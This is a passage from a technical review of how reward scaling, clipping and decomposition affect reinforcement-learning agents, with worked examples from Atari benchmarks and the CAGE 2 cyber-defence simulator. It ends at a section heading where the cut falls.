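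Van Hasselt and colleagues showed why both halves of the method matter by training a network to read binary numbers. Most of the numbers were below 1,024, but every thousandth one was 65,535. Ordinary gradient descent needed a small learning rate to remain stable when the large number appeared, so it learned little in between. Rescaling without the correction allowed a learning rate ten times higher, but each large number spoiled the network's estimates for small ones. PopArt could use the higher rate without spoiling those estimates. A network defender faces a milder version of this problem when a rare disruption interrupts a long run of small penalties.

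They then trained double DQN, an improved version of DQN, on 57 Atari games. With the raw rewards, the typical gradient size varied between games by a factor of more than a million. With PopArt, it stayed roughly between 1 and 20 in 95 per cent of the games. This range is narrow enough for a single learning rate to suit, which is not possible with the raw rewards.

Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019), in *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested PopArt with A2C, first on a chain of nine states. They multiplied the rewards by various factors and measured performance after 5,000 steps in 20 runs each. Ordinary A2C's performance fell quickly as the factor moved away from 1 in either direction, while A2C with PopArt did well across several orders of magnitude. The agent stored its values in a table, so a fixed learning rate is evidently enough to cause this sensitivity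 without the deep networks that Henderson and colleagues had suspected.

Hessel and colleagues trained A2C on the 57 Atari games using a neural network, gradient clipping and RMSProp, an optimiser that rescales gradients much as Adam does. The agent still performed very poorly on raw rewards, and PopArt greatly improved its performance.

Schaul and colleagues found a simpler formula. They divide each prediction error by a number $\sigma$ computed from the rewards $R$ and returns $G$ seen so far:

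$$\sigma^2 = \mathrm{Var}[R] + \mathrm{Var}[\gamma]\;\mathbb{E}[G^2]$$

The discount has a variance because the formula sets it to zero on the last step of an episode. Multiplying every reward by ten also multiplies $\sigma$ by ten, so the scaled errors stay the same. Adding a constant to every reward leaves $\mathrm{Var}[R]$ unchanged but still changes $\sigma$ through the $\mathbb{E}[G^2]$ term.

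They tested this return-based scaling on the same 57 games, with one run per game. It made no meaningful difference for an agent with a single value estimate, probably because Adam was already cancelling most of the scale. It greatly improved the performance of a second agent, which had ten value estimates on top of shared layers, one for each combination of five discounts and two versions of the reward. Without the scaling, the largest losses dominated the shared layers. An optimiser can cancel a factor common to the whole gradient, but it cannot rebalance individual losses after they have been added together.

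The two methods differ in how much past data they use. PopArt follows recent returns, which can make it unstable. In the Atari game *Asterix*, the score resets to zero on reaching a million, which gives the agent a sudden penalty of a million points. Schaul and colleagues found that PopArt's scale jumped and the agent's performance collapsed repeatedly, whereas their own method, which averages over all past data, stayed stable. In CAGE 2, however, averaging over all past data would make the errors very small once the defender had improved. A good defender loses only about a hundredth as many points to the B-line attacker as an undefended network does, so large early losses would keep $\sigma$ high long after the defender had learned to avoid them, and the remaining penalties would be small by comparison.

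### Reward clipping changes priorities as well as scale

The original DQN handled differences in scale by clipping every reward to the range from −1 to 1. Unlike dividing all rewards by the same number, clipping changes the ratios between them. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, eating a ghost earns at least 100 points and a pellet far fewer, but after clipping both are worth 1. Van Hasselt and colleagues found that an agent trained with clipped rewards showed no preference for ghosts over pellets, while an agent trained with PopArt and the true rewards learned to chase ghosts and scored higher.

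In CAGE 2, clipping would remove the difference between the penalties for a disruption and a restore. It would also make the agent's priorities depend on the reward scale, because the limit stays at 1 when the penalties grow or shrink.

| Event | Original penalty | Clipped at 1 | Multiplied by 10, then clipped | Divided by 10, then clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User host lost, per step | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 |
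| Server lost, per step | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Restore | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Disruption, per step | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The table treats each event separately, but the simulator adds up all the penalties in a step, and clipping the total is worse. An attacker needs root access to the operational server before disrupting it, so the defender is normally already losing one point per step when the disruption happens, and after clipping the disruption adds no penalty. Restoring a machine also adds no penalty in any step when the attacker still holds a server. The most a defender can lose in one step is 15.7 points, so the designer could divide all the penalties by 16 to keep every total within the clipping limit without changing any ratio.

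The original DQN also clipped prediction errors to the same range, which can make an agent underestimate rare, large penalties. Suppose an action carries a one in ten chance of a 10-point disruption and no other penalty. Its expected reward is −1, the same as a restore. With errors limited to 1, nine samples in ten raise the estimate $q$ towards zero by an amount proportional to $|q|$, and one in ten lowers it by an amount proportional to 1 instead of nearly 10. These balance when $0.9|q| = 0.1$, so the estimate settles at about −0.11. The agent would treat the risk of disruption as about one-ninth as bad as a restore. If the designer divides all rewards by ten, the errors stay within the limit and both estimates come out correctly at −0.1. This rescaling doesn't change the best policy, but it removes the agent's mistaken preference for the risky action.

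Clipping nevertheless works well in many games. Double DQN with PopArt did at least as well as the clipped version in 32 of 57 games, with a median difference of only 0.4 per cent. In *Time Pilot*, the agent with true rewards rushed to shoot a valuable mothership, while the clipped agent shot at everything and scored more in the long run. Hessel and colleagues found that clipping did clearly better than PopArt overall with A2C, although PopArt did better in some games, such as *Centipede*. Counting rewards instead of adding up their values is a good strategy in many Atari games, but not in network defence, where preventing one disruption is supposed to justify several restores.

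### Whether newer methods have removed the sensitivity

DreamerV3, an agent that learns partly from imagined experience, handles tasks with very different rewards using the same settings. In *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks*, Sullivan, Huang and colleagues (2023) added DreamerV3's techniques to PPO. The most useful was to have the critic predict a compressed return, $\mathrm{sign}(x)\ln(|x|+1)$, then convert the prediction back. On Atari with raw rewards, the techniques recovered most of the performance that PPO gets from reward clipping. They made little difference when rewards were clipped, and performance was slightly worse on robot control tasks whose rewards were already in a sensible range.

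Compression also makes the critic underestimate rare losses. With a one-in-ten chance of losing 10 points, the average compressed return is −0.24, which converts back to −0.27, while the true average is −1. This matters less in PPO than it would in DQN, because PPO uses the critic mainly as a baseline for comparing actions.

More recent results show the problem remains. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) compares A2C with and without PopArt on Catch, a simple game, using 12 runs at each of three reward scales.

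| Reward scale | Score of A2C | Score of A2C with PopArt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.993 | 0.975 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.996 |

PopArt fully corrected the problem at the large reward scale but did not help at the small one. A fixed entropy bonus could explain this if the policy's gradient was not normalised, because the bonus would overwhelm a gradient a thousand times smaller than usual.

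DQN agents also remain sensitive to the overall size of rewards. *On the Importance of Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning-based Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) describes double DQN agents trained to adjust a setting of an optimisation algorithm while the algorithm ran. On problems of size 100, scaling the rewards by problem size raised the rate at which training produced good policies from 0.05 to 0.29. However, the best policies appeared early in training, and performance later became erratic.

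When one network learns several tasks, the relative size of their rewards is still a problem. *ARROW* (2026) trained a single policy on several Atari games and found that the games with the largest returns dominated the updates, while the policy effectively ignored the others. It corrected this by setting a separate reward scale for each game by hand, from 0.001 to 1. *EasyPPO* (2026) reports a similar imbalance in language-model training, where prompts with more variable returns had too much influence on the critic. Dividing each prompt's critic loss by the standard deviation of its returns evened out the gradients.

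Some newer algorithms don't use a critic. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), common in language-model training, compares several answers to the same prompt and normalises their rewards within the group. *ViRA* (2026) proves that multiplying all the rewards in a group by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, does not change GRPO's advantages. This removes the problem of overall scale, but when there are several rewards, normalising can change the balance between them.

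### Adding a constant to a network defender's reward

In a task of fixed length, adding a constant to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, just as multiplying does. In 2026, Bates and colleagues tested whether adding a constant also leaves learning unchanged. They trained PPO agents on a network of ten machines in Yawning Titan, a simpler simulator than CAGE 2. The reward was $1-c$ when no machine was compromised and $-c$ otherwise. They tried five values of $c$, from −0.5 to 1.5, with 25 runs each.

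In a long episode, subtracting $c$ from every reward lowers the value of every state by $c/(1-\gamma)$. With the discount factor $\gamma = 0.92$ used in their calculation, a shift of 1.5 moves the critic's targets by 18.75 points. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it would move them by 150. The critic starts near zero and has to learn this offset before it can distinguish good states from bad ones.

In Bates and colleagues' first runs, $c$ had a large effect on performance. They traced this to shared gradient clipping, because the critic's large errors used up the limit and the policy barely learned. They report no scores for these runs. They then gave the policy and the critic separate networks, clipped each gradient separately and tuned some other settings. The table gives the results when the defender could place decoys as well as scan and restore. The scores are the average number of compromised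 machines per step, so lower is better.

| Shift $c$ | Value of a fully compromised network | Critic's gradient divided by policy's | Score, attacker moves first | Score, defender moves first | Score, balanced order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 6.25 | 7.7 | 1.21 | 0.15 | 2.02 |
| 0 | 0 | 4.3 | 1.13 | 0.00 | 2.69 |
| 0.5 | −6.25 | 5.7 | 0.90 | 0.31 | 2.40 |
| 1 | −12.5 | 9.7 | 0.94 | 0.27 | 2.67 |
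| 1.5 | −18.75 | 14.4 | 1.36 | 0.00 | 4.98 |

The critic's gradient was 4.3 times the size of the policy's with no shift and 14.4 times at $c = 1.5$. If the two had shared one clipping limit, the policy would therefore have received a much smaller share of each update. With separate clipping, performance varied little in most settings. When the defender could only scan and restore, the scores were identical for all five shifts, apart from one failed run out of 25 at $c = 1.5$ when the defender moved first. The main exception was the balanced order with decoys, where the largest shift nearly doubled the number of compromised machines.

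Bates and colleagues changed the networks, the clipping and the other settings together, so we cannot tell how much of the improvement came from separate clipping. The gradient ratios also do not quite fit the idea that the critic has difficulty with values far from zero. They are averages over the last fifth of training, when a successful defender keeps the network almost entirely clean. The value of a clean network is $(1-c)/(1-\gamma)$, which is zero at $c = 1$, yet the ratio at $c = 1$ was more than twice as high as with no shift. The ratio follows the value of a fully compromised network more closely, even though a well-trained agent rarely encounters one.

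## What happened when a network defender's penalties were rescaled

In 2023, Bates and colleagues changed both the scale and the ratios of the CAGE 2 penalties. They trained the same PPO defender with four sets of penalties and compared the results on the original score. Against the B-line attacker, all four sets led to almost the same final score. Against Meander, agents trained with two of the sets lost about two and a half times as many points as the others, and one of those two sets kept the original ratios.

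### The defender and the four sets of penalties

The defender had won the CAGE 2 contest. Its designers started with a variant of DQN but switched to PPO because they worried about unstable training. Plain PPO chose decoys badly, sometimes placing the same one twice on a machine. The designers therefore gave the agent a single decoy action and used a fixed rule to pick the most effective decoy for each machine.

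Bates and colleagues retrained this agent on the August 2022 version of the simulator, which fixed two faults. One had made an exploit fail on user hosts 3 and 4, and the other had made the defender's first observation show scans on every machine. The fixes made B-line harder to stop but hardly affected Meander, whose average damage over 100 steps went from 16.6 to 17.0 points. The team reproduced the contest scores by training the agent on the unpatched simulator, so the fixes explain the change.

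For each set of penalties and each attacker, the team trained 15 agents from scratch for 75,000 episodes. They then ran the trained agents for 1,000 episodes at each of three lengths: 30, 50 and 100 steps. At every step the simulator produced both the altered reward, which the agent learned from, and the original reward, which they used for scoring.

| Event | Original | Divided by 10 | Multiplied by 10 | Disproportionate |
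|---|---|---|---|---|
| User or operational host lost, per step | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Server lost, per step | 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 10 |
| Restore | 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 10 |
| Disruption, per step | 10 | 1 | 100 | 100 |

The team called the set of penalties divided by ten "normalised", but only divided them and did not use their mean or standard deviation.

The team describes the disproportionate set as raising the penalties for attacks on the operational server. However, the paper lists penalties by size rather than by event, and raising every penalty in the range 1 to 10 also affects the enterprise servers and the defender's own restores. The penalties for restores, lost servers and disruption therefore keep their original ratios to one another, and only the penalty for a lost host becomes relatively smaller. The disproportionate set is the same as the set in which every penalty is multiplied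 by ten, except that a lost host has a penalty of 0.1 instead of 1. Comparing agents trained on these two sets shows the effect of changing that one penalty.

### Scores against the two attackers

The table gives average scores on the original reward, with the standard deviation over 100 steps in brackets.

| Penalties in training | B-line, 100 steps | Meander, 30 steps | Meander, 50 steps | Meander, 100 steps |
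|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −15.993 (5.491) | −5.624 | −8.894 | −16.996 (4.285) |
| Divided by 10 | −15.946 (5.271) | −7.077 | −16.995 | −43.695 (4.760) |
| Multiplied by 10 | −16.132 (5.690) | −5.630 | −8.893 | −17.237 (8.202) |
| Disproportionate | −15.680 (4.875) | −6.814 | −16.267 | −42.210 (6.544) |

Against B-line, rescaling the penalties mainly affected how fast the agents learned. Agents trained with either set of larger penalties scored best for the first 10,000 episodes, and those trained with penalties divided by ten took much longer to catch up. A designer with a limited training budget could therefore benefit from larger penalties even though they did not improve the final result.

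Against Meander, the agents trained on divided penalties again learned the slowest, but they also levelled off at a much worse score. The disproportionate agents kept pace with the baseline for about 6,000 episodes and then stopped improving, while the baseline agents and those trained on multiplied penalties continued to improve.

Both weaker groups still prevented most of the damage, since an undefended network loses 972 points to Meander over 100 steps. But they did badly by contest standards. In the organisers' results, Kiely and colleagues list at least thirteen entries that lost fewer than 31 points on average in the same test.

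The agents trained on multiplied penalties had almost the same average score as the baseline against Meander, but their standard deviation over 100 steps was nearly twice as large. One episode in a thousand with an extra loss of 220 points would explain this, raising the standard deviation from 4.3 to about 8.2 but the average loss by only 0.2. Such an episode would matter to the owner of a real network, but the paper does not report the worst episodes, so it is unclear whether one occurred.

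### What the weaker agents may have been doing

Judging by the scores at different episode lengths, the baseline agents lost about 0.16 points a step to Meander between steps 50 and 100. The agents trained on divided penalties lost 0.53 and the disproportionate agents 0.52. The defender loses 0.4 points a step if Meander holds all four user hosts other than User 0. A defender that gave up those hosts but mostly kept the attacker out of the servers would therefore lose about as much as the agents in these last two groups did.

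Other explanations are possible, such as the defender losing one server for a third of the time. Frequent disruption is less likely, because each step of it subtracts ten points, which would probably have made the scores vary more from episode to episode than they did.

Giving up the user hosts would also explain why the same penalties did so little harm against B-line. B-line needs only one of those hosts, whereas Meander tries to take them all, so a defender that ignores the 0.1 penalty stands to lose much more against Meander. Bates and colleagues did not publish how many machines these agents lost or how often they restored them, and those figures would have helped test this explanation.

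### Poor learning or different priorities

The agents trained on divided penalties clearly learned badly, even when judged by their own training reward. That reward was a tenth of the original score, so their average of −43.7 against Meander was −4.37 on it. The baseline agents' policies would have earned −1.70, so the agents missed a much better policy. Discounting is unlikely to change this comparison, because they did worse than the baseline at all three episode lengths.

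Bates and colleagues suggest that such small, infrequent penalties gave the agent too weak a signal. PPO's entropy bonus, which has more influence when rewards are small, may have added to the problem if the code did not normalise the advantages. Bates and colleagues do not say whether it did, but the gap in results suggests that some part of the algorithm still depended on the size of the rewards.

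The disproportionate agents may have learned well and still scored badly, because their training reward differed from the original score. Let $H$ be an agent's losses from hosts and $S$ its losses from servers, restores and disruption, both measured with the original penalties. Its loss on the original score is $H + S$. If each penalty in a step changes separately, its loss on the disproportionate reward is

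$$H + 10S = (H + S) + 9S$$

Against Meander, the disproportionate agents lost 25.2 points more than the baseline on the original score. Ignoring discounting, they would still beat the baseline on their own reward if their $S$ was more than $25.2/9 = 2.8$ points lower, which would take only three fewer restores per episode. The score of −42.2 therefore does not show whether these agents failed to learn or learned to give less priority to user hosts.

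The restore penalty is one reason the agents might have given up those hosts. With the disproportionate penalties, a restore never reduces the host penalty by enough to make up for the restore penalty alone. An agent that had learned this might therefore leave the user hosts to Meander and concentrate on the servers. Bates and colleagues did not test this explanation. It also cannot account for the agents trained on divided penalties, because dividing every penalty by the same number leaves the break-even point unchanged.

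The learning curves do not show whether the agent was learning different priorities or getting stuck on a poor policy. In either case, its results on the original score would be expected to improve at first and then level off.

Two further tests could separate these explanations. The first would score the baseline agents on the disproportionate reward. If they outscored the agents trained on that reward, the latter had learned badly. The second would train agents on the disproportionate penalties divided by ten, which gives 0.01 for a lost host, 1 for a lost server or a restore, and 10 for disruption. This keeps the new ratios but returns the larger penalties to their original size. The study tried three scales with the original ratios but only one with the new ratios, so it could not separate the effect of the ratios from that of the scale.

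### Adding positive rewards

In a second experiment, Bates and colleagues replaced every reward of zero with 0.1 or 1, to give the agent more frequent feedback and an incentive to keep the network healthy. In a third, they added a curiosity bonus instead. The table shows the scores on the original reward after 100 steps, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Reward in training | B-line | Meander |
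|---|---|---|
| Original | −15.993 (5.491) | −16.996 (4.285) |
| 0.1 in place of 0 | −15.457 (4.955) | −17.005 (5.77) |
| 1 in place of 0 | −15.849 (5.111) | −17.205 (6.42) |
| Original plus curiosity bonus | −18.127 (9.990) | −18.967 (7.807) |

The positive rewards made little difference. The smaller reward gave slightly better averages against B-line at all three episode lengths, but the team found no statistically significant improvement. They describe the larger reward as harmful against Meander, although the gap of 0.2 points is small compared with the standard deviation of 6.4.

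The scores hardly changed, although by the break-even calculation the larger reward should make the defender restore user hosts far more readily. Perhaps the baseline agents already restored user hosts quickly to protect the servers, so a stronger incentive had little effect.

The team also checked whether the agents would exploit the positive reward by avoiding scans of machines that might be compromised, and concluded that they did not. This is weak evidence that the reward is safe from this exploit, because CAGE 2 computes the reward from the true state of the network, and a defender that avoids scanning a compromised machine still receives the penalty. A reward based on the defender's own alerts would be easier to exploit.

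### Adding a curiosity bonus

For the curiosity experiment, the team added a module that predicted the next state from the current state and the agent's action. The agent received a bonus when the prediction was wrong, which encouraged it to try actions with unfamiliar results. The combined reward weighted the original reward at 0.9 and the bonus at 0.1.

Curiosity worsened the average score against both attackers and made the results more variable. In earlier work, curiosity had helped against B-line. The winning team in the first CAGE contest reported that curiosity nearly doubled the performance of its B-line defender. In a CAGE 2 entry, curiosity improved the best scores against B-line from about −10 to between −2 and −4, but showed no benefit against Meander.

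Bates and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. The fixed rule for choosing decoys had already removed much of the need to explore, and curiosity may previously have helped agents find strategies that exploited faults in the simulator. A bonus a hundred times larger did not help, but they tested it on only one agent for 30,000 steps, or 300 full-length episodes, while the main runs lasted 75,000 episodes.

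### How reliable the comparisons are

Training 15 agents for each condition partly protects against lucky and unlucky runs, but the significance tests are hard to interpret. The paper reports a P-value of 0.98 for the difference between the baseline and the divided penalties against B-line. The P-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the true averages were equal. A high value means there was no evidence of a difference in the test, but it doesn't show that the two sets perform equally well.

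The paper also does not state the sample size behind the tests. A standard t-test on the published averages and standard deviations gives a P-value of 0.98 for a sample of 15 and about 0.85 for a sample of 1,000. Sample size matters more for the small positive reward. The P-value for its improvement against B-line over 100 steps is about 0.8 with a sample of 15 and about 0.02 with a sample of 1,000, which would usually count as significant.

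The right sample size for judging a training method is 15, the number of agents, because episodes played by the same agent are not independent tests of the method. The calculation then needs the variation between the agents' average scores. The published standard deviations appear to describe the variation between episodes, which is usually much larger, so using them with a sample of 15 can hide real differences. The gap of about 26 points against Meander is large enough to be significant either way.

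All the agents used PPO with the winning entry's settings, including a learning rate of 0.002. The contest team had chosen these settings for the original penalties, which may have given the baseline an advantage. With a different learning rate or a smaller entropy bonus, the agents trained on divided penalties might have matched the baseline. The results show what can happen when a designer rescales the penalties and changes nothing else, which is common in practice, but they do not show that small penalties are always harmful.

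Faults in the simulator also make the result less certain. After the study, Emerson and colleagues reported more faults in CAGE 2, including a decoy that the simulator mistook for another, a decoy that the defender could not remove, and attacks on some machines that did not show up in the defender's observations. The same faults were present under all four sets of penalties, so they alone cannot explain the gap against Meander. But the simulator's unreliable penalty for compromised machines could have made an already weak signal harder to learn from, and repeating the study on the corrected simulator might give a different gap.

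Bates and colleagues (2026) call the 2023 results "inconclusive". They point out that the earlier study judged agents only by total reward and did not examine other algorithms, the order in which attacker and defender move, the risk of very bad episodes, or larger networks. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) recommends also recording which machines the attacker reaches and which actions the defender takes. Those records would have shown whether the weaker agents in 2023 were giving up the user hosts.

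### A related experiment in another simulator

The 2026 paper still names the 2023 study as the closest earlier work, which suggests that its authors knew of no direct replication. In a related experiment, reported in *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025), Mukherjee, Chatterjee and colleagues trained PPO defenders on a 15-host network in Cyberwheel, a different simulator. The defender could place a decoy, remove one or do nothing. A language model proposed new rewards meant to make the defender more proactive.

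| Action | Original reward | First proactive version | Second proactive version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | −5 | −5 |
| Place a decoy | −20 | +20 | −5 |
| Remove a decoy | −1 | −10 | −10 |

The new versions also added smaller recurring rewards and penalties. With the original rewards for the attacker's actions, the defender that earned 20 points for placing a decoy placed far more decoys than the other two, but it did not protect the network any better. In 95 per cent of episodes, the attacker needed more than 15 steps to do damage against the original defender, compared with more than 11 against either proactive defender.

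The team also changed the rewards attached to the attacker's actions, to represent either an aggressive or a stealthy attacker. The attacker's behaviour stayed the same, so any change in the defender had to come from the rewards or from chance. The second proactive version did best in both cases, at 15 steps against the original defender's 10 with the aggressive attacker's rewards, and 18 against 13 with the stealthy attacker's.

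These results support the idea that changing the ratios between rewards can change a defender's behaviour. They do not show what rescaling alone does, because Mukherjee and colleagues changed several ratios, the rewards' overall size and the sign of one reward at the same time. The differences in protection are also uncertain. The team evaluated each defender on only 50 episodes, so each 95 per cent figure depends on the two or three episodes in which the attacker succeeded fastest.

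## Why splitting one reward into objectives can shift priorities

In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Automated Resilient Cyber Defence*, O'Driscoll, Hagen and colleagues (2024) infer that a defender trained on separate reward components should show different priorities. They cite the finding of Bates and colleagues, from 2023 experiments on CAGE 2, that training is sensitive to the relative size of the components. But splitting a reward does not by itself change an agent's priorities. They can shift if the designer picks new weights, if the rule for combining the objectives is not a weighted sum, or if the separate critics make errors that a single critic would not.

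### Vector rewards and linear scalarisation

A vector reward keeps one number for each objective instead of adding them up:

$$\mathbf{r}_t = (c_{1,t},\ c_{2,t},\ \dots,\ c_{n,t})$$

Multi-objective reinforcement learning trains agents on rewards of this kind. Each policy then has one expected return per objective, $(J_1(\pi), \dots, J_n(\pi))$, and two policies often each do better on a different objective. For example, one defender may lose fewer servers while another interrupts fewer users. A third defender that loses more servers and interrupts more users than the first is worse on both objectives, so there is no reason to choose it. The Pareto front is the set of policies that remain after removing all such inferior ones.

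To pick one policy from the front, the designer needs a scalarisation, a rule that turns the list into a single number. Linear scalarisation multiplies each objective by a weight and adds the results. The CAGE 2 reward is already a linear scalarisation, with weights that the organisers fixed in advance. O'Driscoll and colleagues object that the network's owner therefore cannot change the trade-off after training.

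### Why splitting alone changes nothing

For any policy $\pi$, the value of a state is the weighted sum of its component values $V_i^\pi(s)$, and the same holds for the action values $Q_i^\pi(s,a)$. Subtracting the state values from the action values gives the same rule for advantages:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = \sum_i w_i\,A_i^\pi(s,a)$$

Suppose restoring a server has an advantage of +3 on security and −1 on the restore penalty, both in the original CAGE 2 points. The combined advantage is +2, which is what a single critic for the summed reward would give, so the policy gets the same update. For the two to match, all the components must share one discount factor, because a lower factor on one component would make its later rewards count for less.

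The equality does not even need perfect critics. PPO builds its advantage estimates from prediction errors of the form

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

and these are also sums over components. If the single critic's output equals the weighted sum of the separate critics' outputs, the estimated advantages are equal too. The multi-objective PPO that O'Driscoll and colleagues used works this way. It estimates an advantage for each objective, combines them with the user's weights, and only then computes the loss. Normalising the combined advantage preserves the equality, but normalising each component first changes the weights, a common problem when language models have several rewards.

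The order of steps also matters for PPO's clipping. *Automated Hybrid Reward Scheduling via Large Language Models for Robotic Skill Learning* (2025) describes a version of PPO that computes a policy gradient for each component's advantage and then adds up the gradients. Without clipping, this gives the same result as adding the advantages first, but with clipping, the split may change the result slightly. Suppose an action has component advantages of +3 and −2, and its probability has already risen by 30 per cent when the clipping limit is 20 per cent. The total advantage is +1, so ordinary PPO doesn't change the probability any further. If the code clips each component separately, the +3 has no further effect, but the −2 still lowers the probability until the increase is back to 20 per cent.

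### New weights and new errors

A designer who splits a reward has to choose weights again, and the effect of equal weights depends on the units. If each CAGE 2 stream already includes the original penalties, equal weights keep all the ratios. If the streams are plain counts of lost hosts, lost servers, restores and steps of disruption, the original weights are 0.1, 1, 1 and 10. With equal weights instead, the defender should accept at most one restore to prevent a step of disruption, rather than up to ten. It should also be willing to restore a user host to avoid losing it for a single step.

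Each critic also makes its own errors. If the estimate for component $i$ is off by $e_i$, the combined estimate is off by $\sum_i w_i e_i$. Suppose a critic predicts how many steps of disruption will follow an action, and its prediction is 0.1 too low. With a weight of 10, that makes the action look one point better than it is, as much as the penalty for a restore. An error of this size can change which action a DQN agent chooses.

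Errors like this are more likely if the critics share layers and predict plain counts. In an undefended network, the count of lost hosts can rise by seven at every step, but the count of disruptions can rise by at most one. The critic for lost hosts will therefore tend to have the largest errors and dominate the training of the shared layers, as in the Atari experiments of Schaul and colleagues. The shared layers would then learn most about lost hosts, the component with the smallest weight.

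However, splitting can make learning easier, because each component may depend on only a small part of the state. Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* on a five-by-five grid with five pieces of fruit. They computed the correct values in advance and trained networks to reproduce them from 1,000 examples. The optimal values for the whole task were hard to learn because they depend on the best order for collecting all the fruit. A simpler target, which adds up the value of going straight to each fruit, was easier to learn, and keeping a separate output for each fruit made learning faster still. The simpler target leads to a worse policy when the values are exact, but it led to a better one when the networks had only 1,000 examples to learn from.

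### Q-decomposition and the choice of the next action

That simpler target can change an agent's priorities even when every critic learns its own target perfectly. *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) describes this problem in a design where several subagents each learn from their own reward. Each subagent sends a central arbitrator its value for every possible action, and the arbitrator takes the action with the highest total. The paper compares two ways for the subagents to learn.

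With Sarsa, a method that learns the value of the policy the agent is following, each subagent's target uses the action $a'$ that the arbitrator picks next:

$$y_i = r_i + \gamma\,Q_i(s', a')$$

With Q-learning, the method behind DQN, each target uses the best next action for that component alone:

$$y_i = r_i + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_i(s', a')$$

Sarsa leads to the best policy for the whole task, while Q-learning generally does not. The reason is that

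$$\sum_i w_i \max_{a'} Q_i(s',a') \;\ge\; \max_{a'} \sum_i w_i\,Q_i(s',a')$$

On the left, each component is valued using the next action that is best for that component, although the agent can take only one action. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) credits Russell and Zimdars with naming this mistake the "illusion of control".

A simplified version of CAGE 2 shows how splitting the reward can shift priorities. An attacker holds one user host, and the defender loses 0.1 points each step that this continues. The defender can wait, or take a 1-point penalty to restore the host. The attacker never spreads and never returns after a restore. The discount factor is 0.99. One critic covers the host penalty and another covers the restore penalty.

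| | Wait | Restore |
|---|---|---|
| Host critic, own best next action | −0.1 | 0 |
| Restore critic, own best next action | 0 | −1 |
| **Total** | **−0.1** | **−1** |
| Host critic, shared next action | −0.1 | 0 |
| Restore critic, shared next action | −0.99 | −1 |
| **Total** | **−1.09** | **−1** |

In the top half, the host critic's value for waiting includes a restore at the next step, while the restore critic's value includes no restore at any step, so waiting appears to lose only 0.1 points. The same values apply at the next step, so the defender waits forever and loses 10 points in total. In the bottom half, both critics use a restore as the next action, and their total is correctly higher for restoring at once.

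Although the weights are the same in both halves, the defender with separate futures restores a host only if the penalty for losing it for one step exceeds the restore penalty. The designer would have to raise the host penalty from 0.1 to more than 1 to get it to restore at all. This defender behaves as if its designer had set the restore penalty too high.

### What happened when agents used separate futures

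Van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) deliberately used separate maximisation in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*. Their architecture has one output, or head, for each reward component. In its basic form, each head learns using its own best next action, and the agent acts on the sum of the heads' values. They acknowledged that the resulting policy is generally not optimal, but accepted this because the values were easier for a network to learn.

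They also tried a target in which every head learns the value of acting at random. Since all the heads evaluate the same policy, their values sum to exactly the random policy's value on the full reward. Choosing the action with the highest sum improves on random behaviour but may be far from optimal. In a task with five pieces of fruit on a ten-by-ten grid, the architecture beat DQN with an identical network, and the random-policy target worked better than having each head maximise its own reward.

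For the Atari game *Ms. Pac-Man*, the team gave each pellet, fruit and ghost its own value, again based on random behaviour. The agent scored 25,304 points from the standard start, compared with 15,693 for a human player and 6,673 for the best earlier method. It had a good deal of built-in knowledge, including the objects' positions on the screen. Those positions alone do not explain the improvement, because A3C, a standard actor-critic method, scored only 2,423 when given the same information.

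An early version of the agent reached about 10,000 points and then got worse, avoiding the ghosts more as it learned. When only a few pellets remained, their combined value was too small to outweigh the values for avoiding ghosts, so the agent had trouble finishing levels. Van Seijen and colleagues fixed this by changing the ghost multiplier from −1,000 to −10 and rescaling the combined value of all point-scoring objects to between 0 and 1, so that the last few pellets still influenced the agent. This helped the agent, but it also made the weight of points relative to safety vary from one situation to the next.

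Laroche and colleagues worked out when separate maximisation leaves an agent stuck in a state, which they call an attractor. Suppose the agent can stay put or move to one of two goals, worth $r_1$ and $r_2$, and reaching either goal ends the episode. The total for staying is $\gamma r_1 + \gamma r_2$, as if the agent could still collect both rewards. If each goal is worth 1 and the discount is 0.9, staying appears to be worth 1.8 and moving to either goal only 1, so the agent never moves. This happens whenever $\gamma$ is greater than both $r_1/(r_1+r_2)$ and $r_2/(r_1+r_2)$.

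The goals need not exclude each other. In another of their examples, an agent stands against a wall with one fruit nearby in each of the three open directions. Moving towards any fruit takes the agent further from the other two. At any discount factor between 0.5 and 1, the agent prefers to keep walking into the wall.

They saw the same behaviour in Pac-Boy, a simplified maze game with fruit worth 1 point each and ghosts that take away 10. With separate maximisation and a discount of 0.9, the agent went to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. Lowering the discount to 0.4 gave nearly optimal play, but the agent then struggled to detect distant fruit when the team added noise to the rewards. With the shared next action, the agent played nearly optimally at a discount of 0.9 and tolerated much more noise.

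Laroche and colleagues also proved that critics trained on the shared next action recover the best policy for the summed reward if each critic observes the full state. The guarantee no longer holds if each critic observes only its own part of the network, because it cannot always predict which action the whole agent will take.

PPO's critics estimate the returns of the policy the agent is following, so they avoid the problem of separate futures, where each reward component's value assumes that later actions will serve that component alone. Designers who split the reward of a DQN agent have to be more careful. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021) compares two learning targets. The Hybrid Reward Architecture takes a separate maximum for each component, which creates the problem. A later method called RD² avoids it by using the action with the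 highest summed value for every component. The two formulas differ only in whether the maximum is taken before or after the sum, so the mistake would be easy to miss in code.

### A compromise that no weighted sum selects

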